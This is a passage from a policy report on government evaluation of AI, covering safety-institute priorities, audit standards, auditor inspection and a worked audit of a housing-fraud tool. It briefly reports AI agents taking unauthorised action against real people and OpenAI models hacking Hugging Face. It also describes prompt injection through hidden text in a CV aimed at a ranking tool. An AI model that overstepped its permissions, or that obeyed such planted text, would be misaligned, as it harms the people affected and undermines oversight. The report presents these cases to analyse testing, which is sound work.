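| Other assessments of Chinese models | 3: DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 | 0 |
| Methods and access for evaluations in general | 4: statistics; monitoring after release; automated tests; an agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined | 2: a tool that decides when to stop a test; international best practice |
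| Standards for AI agents | 1 | 0 |
| Government purchasing of AI | 1 | 0 |
| A particular everyday use, such as hiring, lending or health | 0 | 0 |

Five of the 16 entries concern severe risks, or eight if the other three assessments of Chinese models are included, which are hard to classify. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model with downloadable weights at its release, which is as relevant to competition as to danger. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) fits more clearly under severe risks.

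The critics are therefore right that everyday uses get little attention, but the other work isn't all about severe risks. The largest group, with six entries, is work on methods. The entry closest to an everyday use is the centre's agreement to support testing when federal agencies buy AI, and that agreement covers government software in general.

The count is a weak guide to how staff spend their time, because a notice about an agreement counts the same as a month of testing. The laboratories also keep some results on weapons and hacking confidential, so public lists probably understate that work. Four posts are too few to show what share of the British institute's work goes to each subject.

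A pause in publication also affected the American list. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking since August why it no longer released reports on how safely AI systems performed. The centre had resumed publishing by 24 November, when it released a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment until February. The guide describes evaluation methods but doesn't report how any model performed.

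NIST's work on AI also extends beyond this centre. Its Information Technology Laboratory runs one programme to help organisations assess the effects of AI they have deployed, and another on tools for detecting deepfakes in court evidence. In spring 2026 NIST and the White House science office held round tables on removing barriers to AI adoption in healthcare, education and finance. These may help hospitals that want to buy AI more than patients whom it misdiagnoses.

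### Skills that carry over

Much of what the laboratories know about measurement is useful for ordinary systems. In October 2026 the American centre and the company Scale AI produced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 models, which answered about half of the questions correctly on average, and that the best reached 67%. If the 600 questions are a fair sample of similar ones, the 67% score has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The same calculation would work for 600 questions to a benefits chatbot, and so would the precaution of keeping the questions secret so that developers can't train a model on the answers.

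Agencies could also adapt the centre's tests of AI agents to hiring software built on a language model. The centre's staff built an imitation office computer system, filled it with thousands of realistic files, and looked for hidden instructions that could take control of an agent. A job applicant could try the same trick by putting invisible text in a CV that tells the ranking tool to place it first.

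"Uplift" is how much an AI system adds to what a person can already do. To measure it, a laboratory might give one group of beginners a model, leave another group without it, and compare how far each gets with a laboratory procedure. A health department could similarly assign doctors at random to work with or without a new tool and compare their diagnoses. That would reveal mistakes that testing the tool alone would miss, such as doctors trusting it when it is wrong.

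Other habits from severe-risk testing carry over less well to everyday audits. A severe-risk tester wants to know the most a model can do with skilled help, because a determined attacker can keep trying. If a model has a one-in-five chance of breaking into a network on each independent attempt, an attacker who makes ten attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Someone claiming a benefit usually gets one decision. Software that calculates the right payment in four cases out of five shows considerable ability, but it gets the payment wrong for one claimant in five. An everyday auditor needs the ordinary error rate, broken down by affected group, more than the best result anyone can achieve.

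The subject matter differs even more. A specialist in chemical weapons can't judge whether a benefits rule is lawful or whether an employer's past ratings were fair. Many everyday systems are conventional statistical models with no text prompts to attack. Their errors may come from local records or from the staff who use the systems, and testing a general-purpose model before release can't reveal those errors.

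In 2019 NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms on about 18 million photographs and found that many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some demographic groups as for others. NIST could calculate these rates because government records showed whose face was in each photograph. A laboratory testing hiring software would have no such records for rejected applicants, since nobody knows how well they would have done the job. It could still compare the scores the software gives to invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's demographic group.

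### Whether the concentration makes sense

A small specialist laboratory has good reasons to give priority to severe risks. Government scientists with security clearances can compare a model's answers with classified knowledge about weapons, which a private auditor usually can't do. The harm could also be too large to correct afterwards, whereas someone wrongly refused a loan can at least apply elsewhere or go to court. A few developers supply models to thousands of organisations, so one test before release can protect many people.

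These risks have begun to appear in practice. During a routine cyber test, UK AISI found that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Health and banking regulators already employ people who know their fields. With $10 million a year, the American centre could pay for 40 studies at $250,000 each if it did nothing else, and these would cover few of the everyday AI systems in the country.

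However, everyday systems affect people now, and the regulators responsible for them often have nobody who can design a test. Governments do test ordinary products in other fields. The US road safety agency, for example, crashes cars into walls and publishes the results, according to the Associated Press. Nobody does the equivalent for hiring tools, and a laboratory's approval of the underlying model does not replace such a test. *A five-step roadmap* points out that tests often fail to predict how AI performs in use because test conditions differ from real ones, and recommends different tests for companies that build models and companies that deploy them.

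Technical difficulty explains only part of the gap. The government chose chemistry as the subject of DualChem, and Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the company could build similar benchmarks for any field the government cares about. Scale has reason to be optimistic, since it sells this kind of work. A hiring benchmark would require agreement on what a fair result is, but questions about a benefit's eligibility rules would not, because the law contains the answers.

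Moving the laboratories' present staff to everyday systems would weaken work that few others can do and provide only a handful of people, who know little about welfare or recruitment. The case for sharing the laboratories' methods is much stronger, since a guide to statistics or to testing agents can be used in a second field at no extra cost. Someone in the welfare ministry would still have to adapt the guide, however, and all 12 countries in the parallel audit reported a shortage of AI experts.

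## Deciding what to do while standards are incomplete

A government can improve its evaluation of everyday AI before standards are finished. It can set up a board that keeps revising audit rules, inspect the auditors, prescribe a report format, run its own tests, or share the work with other countries. These options close different gaps and vary greatly in cost.

| Option | Gap it closes | Cost | How it could fail | Closest version tried |
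|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards board that keeps revising its rules | Vague or outdated rules | A small permanent staff; no published estimate | Companies dominate it; audits from different years stop being comparable | US accounting standards board |
| Public inspector of auditors | Careless or biased audits | $362.1 million a year for the US inspector of company auditors | Budget cuts; lenient inspections | The same US inspector |
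| Fixed report format and public archive | Missing figures and lost reports | A form, a website and a few staff | Boilerplate; worthless figures in the right boxes | Public audit reports under the EU's Digital Services Act |
| Tests by the regulator | Dependence on evidence the company chose | Tens of thousands of dollars in computing for a large test, plus staff | Vendors tune their products to the test | US government tests of face recognition |
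| Tests shared between countries | Too little money, too few experts | Split between the partners | Tests miss local harms | A nine-party test in ten languages |

### A board that keeps revising its rules

*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that one-off standards for AI can do harm because they go out of date while people still rely on them. In less than a year, ChatGPT got a new underlying model and gained the ability to read images and then to generate them. An audit standard for the original version would have contained no tests for images. Manheim and colleagues want a permanent board like the one that sets American accounting standards and issues guidance when companies run into a new accounting question.

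Such a board could help in New York, where nobody has defined how much data a "statistically significant" bias audit needs. It could answer an auditor's question within weeks and replace the answer a year later if that answer works badly. The city could do this alone, but a board could serve every city with a similar law.

Manheim and colleagues also warn that companies treat numerical limits as targets. By this reasoning, if a law allowed any impact ratio above 0.80, a company whose tool scored 0.95 might let the ratio fall to save money. But without a limit, the company would have even less reason to stay at 0.95. Publishing the actual ratio beside the limit would keep some pressure on companies to do better than the limit.

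Under the proposal, a coalition of companies, auditors and public bodies would decide the board's funding and structure. If the board employed ten specialists at $200,000 each, they would cost $2 million a year. The companies would have an interest in mild rules and could probably send more people to meetings than the other members. Frequent revisions to the rules would make it hard to compare one year's audits with the next year's, unless auditors reported results under both the old and new rules for a while.

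California considered a similar approach. An earlier version of the state's bill SB 813 would have had a new commission publish standards for assessing AI systems, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 has no such commission. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives an existing state agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must also review these criteria regularly and revise them as technology and best practice change.

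Those criteria are for choosing auditors, not for judging AI systems. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so two designated organisations could test the same hiring tool differently. The scheme is voluntary for AI companies, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the scheme counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case, which is sensible while the tests are immature.

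### Inspecting the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit to oversee auditors of advanced AI the way the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees auditors of listed companies. The nonprofit could inspect an auditor's work by giving a second auditor the same access and seeing whether both reach the same conclusion. It could also withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Government would have the final say on the nonprofit's standards, and people from outside the AI and audit industries would have significant representation on its board to prevent capture.

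They also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how thoroughly an auditor looked:

- **Limited:** the auditor spends a few weeks or months testing one system, with a little inside information.
- **Moderate:** over several months or more, the auditor also studies internal records, interviews staff and repeats some of the company's own tests.
- **High:** auditors have full access to the models for years and can examine anything that concerns them.
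- **Very high:** auditors check the company continuously and can detect deliberate deception.

High and very high assurance were not yet feasible when Brundage and colleagues published their scheme of assurance levels in January 2026. They designed it for frontier AI companies, but a similar label would help a welfare ministry distinguish a three-week test of a benefits algorithm from a year-long examination. The level would show how sure the auditor is of the findings, so an audit could have a high level even if it found that the system was bad.

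Inspecting audits on the American model is expensive. The PCAOB (2025) approved a budget of $362.1 million for 2026. Its *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, in which a board member argues for lower spending, cites a projection of 930 inspected audits by the end of 2024. The 2024 budget was $384.7 million, or about $414,000 per inspected audit, although it also paid for writing rules and disciplining auditors. Inspecting hiring audits should cost far less. If repeating a hiring audit from the original records took ten staff days, one person could check about 20 a year.

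The PCAOB also shows how politics can weaken an inspector. Ho reports in *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* that the board cut its spending by 9.4%, its chair's pay by 52% and other members' pay by 42% after pressure from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which approves its budget. Budget legislation no longer included proposals to dissolve the board, but The Trusted Professional quotes one critic who expects the cuts to harm enforcement most.

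An inspector's own results can be hard to interpret too. In 2026 the PCAOB reported another fall in the share of inspected audits with deficiencies. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, treats this as a sign of meaningful progress. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, questions the improvement because the deficiency rate at the four largest firms fell well below the 17% that the earlier trend would have produced. Either better audits or gentler inspections could explain these figures. The board member who wanted lower spending argued that falling rates justify a smaller staff, but if inspectors were missing faults, a smaller staff would miss even more.

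Inspectors of AI auditors would also have no set standard for passing, so they could check an auditor's arithmetic, records and business ties, but often not whether its verdict was right. Some places have few auditors to inspect. Bramwell (2026) writes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that an Illinois safety law requires audits from a profession that doesn't yet exist. California's companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The draft that AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* summarised in March would also have had the state handle reports of auditors' misconduct.

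Inspection doesn't remove an auditor's dependence on the company either. METR used about $400,000 in computing credits to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI paid for the credits, according to Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. That could reduce the dependence if the body's own funding came without conditions.

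### A fixed report format and a public archive

A government can prescribe what an audit report contains without deciding what counts as a good result. Brundage and colleagues want each report to give its scope, level of assurance, reasoning, exclusions, reservations, recommendations and supporting evidence. For auditors who need more help, *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes a report template, interview questions for each group of people involved, and a table showing who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life.

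Manheim and colleagues would also have audit reports include faults that the company fixed during the audit. Suppose a vendor's hiring tool fails three bias tests, the vendor adjusts it each time, and it passes the fourth. A report containing only the final pass would hide that the vendor's own checks had missed the bias three times, and other vendors would have to discover the same fault themselves. This rule might make companies less willing to let auditors search widely, so it would work best where the law fixes the scope of the audit.

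An archive run by the regulator would prevent employers from overwriting the previous year's audit with the new one, as some did in New York. The regulator could also use it to mark reports as out of date. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusion to lapse when a condition it depends on, such as the model version, changes. Under that rule, a vendor that replaced its ranking model in May could not rely on a March audit until an auditor had reviewed the change.

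The Digital Services Act is the best test of this approach so far. Because its auditors all choose from the same three opinions and companies publish the reports, KPMG could count opinions across platforms and years. Many of those opinions were still hard to compare because the platforms used their own definitions. A form also can't reveal worthless evidence, since an auditor could fill in every box after auditing randomly generated scores. But it would give the regulator a starting point for checking audits, and it would cost less than any of the other options.

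### Tests by the regulator

A regulator that runs its own test doesn't have to rely on data the company may have chosen to make its tool look good. Suppose it submits 1,000 pairs of invented CVs to a ranking tool, identical except for the applicant's sex, and the man scores higher in 540 pairs and the woman in 460. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that large only about 1% of the time. The test wouldn't show how recruiters use the scores.

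Computing is a modest part of the cost. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief by Dias for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, gives figures for HELM, a large academic test of 30 language models. Access to the commercial models cost $38,001, and testing the open ones took about 19,500 hours on specialised chips. At an assumed $2 an hour, the total would be about $77,000, or $2,600 per model. A regulator would spend much more on staff to design the tests, run them and defend the results.

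NIST, a US government agency, has tried testing AI closer to its everyday use. Its ARIA programme has tested seven applications to see whether they work as intended. In some tests, people tried to make an application reveal information it was supposed to protect. Seven is a small number, and NIST can't order a developer to fix anything because it isn't a regulator.

Regulators also need a legal right to test. Brundage and colleagues note that companies' terms of service can deter outside researchers, who risk losing their accounts or being sued, and recommend legal protection for good-faith work. Regulators should also keep some test material secret. If vendors learn that the invented CVs always differ only in the first name, they can remove names before scoring and leave in every other clue to an applicant's sex.

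### Sharing tests between countries

Small countries can't afford all of this alone. According to Dias, India initially set aside about $2 million for AI trust and safety and Brazil about $7 million, compared with $51 million in 2025 for the EU's AI safety body and $36.5 million for Canada's institute.

In 2025, nine partners, including Singapore, Kenya, Japan and the EU, shared the work of testing models in ten languages, among them Kiswahili, Telugu and Malay. They tested for five problems, such as privacy breaches and help with violent crime. They concluded that safeguards were weaker in languages other than English and that machine translation alone wasn't good enough for the test material. A single country would have struggled to find fluent reviewers for all ten languages.

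Some tests need much more than translation. A widely used American set of questions for detecting bias in language models covers race, sex and religion but not caste. To adapt it for India, researchers checked which questions made sense there, had people review them, translated them into seven languages, checked the translations and developed new measures. A country that ran only the original questions could get a reassuring result without testing for kinds of discrimination that matter there.

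Dias wants a global network in which governments, companies, assessors and affected communities exchange methods. Other proposals include shared computing, seconded experts and money from a planned UN fund for AI. The fund could help most with local test data, which commercial developers have less reason to produce for small markets. But joining a network doesn't guarantee influence over its tests, and a 2024 UN survey found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Data protection laws can also stop partners from moving real records across borders, so each country may have to run a shared test on its own data and exchange only the totals.

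### The dispute over common rules

Supporters of standardisation want comparable results. Experts at a Stanford, MIT and Princeton workshop called for standardised evaluation practices and better terminology, according to the CITP Blog. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* argues that common evaluations would lower costs for companies that operate in several countries, even if only some governments made the tests compulsory. Common evaluations would also save public staff time, as a standard audit file would in New York.

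Critics worry that standards could lock in the wrong tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that researchers still struggle to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are supposed to, and that there is little agreement on the key risks. A common rule written now could spread a weak test to every auditor. Brundage and colleagues share this concern and want auditors to be free to choose their methods and to widen an audit when they find something unexpected.

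Uses also differ. In 2025 Singapore paired 17 organisations that use generative AI with 16 specialist testers, and acceptable error rates turned out to be very different for clinical tools and customer service chatbots. The eye-disease test and the clinic's list of phone calls show a clearer contrast than Dias's example, in which bias audits might seek to maximise true positives for loans and minimise false negatives in health care. Those two aims are the same for a fixed group of people, because everyone who should get a positive result is either a true positive or a false negative.

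Dias warns that demanding professional standards could drive assessors in developing countries out of business, since many have unconventional careers and can't easily get internationally recognised credentials. Those assessors may be the only ones who know which local insults a content filter should catch. Some practitioners Dias interviewed therefore want international standards to focus on auditors' expertise and openness rather than on particular methods or thresholds.

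Neither side has much direct evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same material, which a government could do quite cheaply. It could give one hiring tool's records to ten auditors, assign five of them at random to follow a common method, and compare the two groups' results. If the five using the common method agreed with one another but all missed a planted fault, that would support the critics. With only ten auditors the result would be rough, so the government should repeat the experiment with other tools before making the method compulsory.

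### Common evidence with separate criteria

Much of the dispute is about thresholds and test methods. Officials could standardise the evidence and reporting that audits require, and let the people responsible for each use decide which results are acceptable. Manheim and colleagues propose something close to this, with baseline checks for all AI systems, governance checks adapted to each industry, and additional standards for particular applications.

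The recruitment platform described earlier shows why raw counts matter more than a common formula. If every auditor had to report how many women and men applied, passed the filter and reached the top 50, an official could calculate the ratio for the filter, the ranking or the whole process. If a later standard used a different measure of selection, the official could recalculate the results from the old reports, which would not be possible if those reports contained only a ratio such as 0.93.

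The same kind of record works for a credit model or a benefits algorithm. It needs to list the version tested, the people included and left out, the counts for each group, the source of the correct answers, and the auditor's ties to the company. A medical regulator could then set a limit on missed diagnoses, and an equality agency could set one on differences in hiring. California's law takes part of this approach by directing the state agency to align its rules with existing audit standards and, where practicable, to accept audits that companies have already done for similar requirements.

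The compromise has weaknesses. A form with a box for sex but none for disability steers auditors towards examining results by sex rather than by disability. The evidence needed also depends partly on the question, because a count of interviews doesn't show whether the best applicants got the job. Somebody still has to set the limits too, because if governments standardise only the form, the reports will give no basis for passing or failing a system.

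A fixed record is still the best place to start. It would help an inspector repeat an audit, two countries compare their results, and a standards board see which rules cause trouble. It also commits a government to very little, because adding a field to the record next year is easier than withdrawing a pass mark that thousands of companies have built products around.

### One audit report and no standard

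Suppose a city housing agency uses software to flag applications for subsidised flats that may contain forged documents. Staff investigate each flagged application, which delays an honest applicant by two months. The vendor sends the agency a two-page audit report that describes the software as "94% accurate" with "no bias against applicants with foreign documents". No standard sets a limit for either claim.

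Before asking for the figures, the official should write down what the agency needs to decide and which results it would accept. An official who sees the figures first may be tempted to choose a limit the software already meets. The agency in this case is deciding whether to keep delaying applicants the software flags. It sets two provisional limits: at most four honest applicants delayed for each forgery found, and no group of honest applicants flagged more than twice as often as another. The official records that the agency chose these limits itself.

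The official then asks the vendor and the auditor for:

- the audit contract, including the scope, the fee and any restrictions on access or publication
- the version and settings the auditor tested, and those the agency uses now
- the number of applications from each group, including any the auditor left out
- an explanation of how the auditor knew which documents were forged
- a list of faults that the vendor fixed during the audit

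A refusal to answer also goes in the file, because it limits what anyone can conclude. In this case, both reply. The auditor used 10,000 of the agency's old applications, which staff had all checked by hand.

| Application | Foreign documents | Domestic documents | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, not flagged | 1,760 | 7,490 | 9,250 |
| Honest, flagged | 180 | 270 | 450 |
| Forged, flagged | 30 | 120 | 150 |
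| Forged, not flagged | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

The official first recalculates the main claim. The software classified 9,400 of the 10,000 applications correctly, so the 94% accuracy figure is right. But software that flagged nobody would have scored 97%, because only 300 applications contained forgeries. The vendor's software found half of the forgeries, and three out of four people it flagged were honest.

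The auditor based the claim about bias on the software catching half of the forgeries in each group. But the software also wrongly flagged 180 of the 1,940 honest applicants with foreign documents (9.3%) and 270 of the 7,760 with domestic ones (3.5%). The rate for foreign documents is 2.7 times as high, and the gap is far too large to be due to chance. Even the equal detection rates are uncertain, because there were only 60 forgeries among the foreign documents and the true rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 62%.

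The official then considers another 1,000 applications, which the auditor left out because the software couldn't read the scans. The agency had delayed all of them. If all 1,000 applicants were honest, the agency delayed 1,450 of 10,700 honest applicants (13.6%), not 450 of 9,700 (4.6%). On the tested applications, the software meets the agency's first limit, with three honest people delayed for each forgery found. With the unreadable scans included, the figure could be almost ten. The software exceeds the second limit on the tested applications. It also exceeds that limit with the unreadable scans included, unless they came mostly from people with domestic documents, so the official asks for that breakdown as well.

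The vendor has also released a new version since the audit. The official can state what happened in the test but should refuse to draw several conclusions from it.

| What the evidence supports | What the official should refuse to conclude |
|---|---|
| The tested version classified 94% of the readable applications correctly | The software is accurate enough |
| It flagged honest applicants with foreign documents 2.7 times as often in the test | The agency or the vendor broke equality law |
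| The auditor didn't examine age or disability | The software treats older and disabled applicants fairly |
| The vendor has changed the software | The new version has the same faults, or has fixed them |
| The tested applications exceeded one of the agency's provisional limits | The software failed an accepted standard |

The agency can act without any of the conclusions in the right-hand column. It can stop delaying people solely because they were flagged, send the figures to its lawyers, and give the vendor 30 days to run the new version on the same 10,000 applications and the 1,000 unreadable scans. The official files the counts with the report so that, if a proper standard is developed, a successor can apply it to them.
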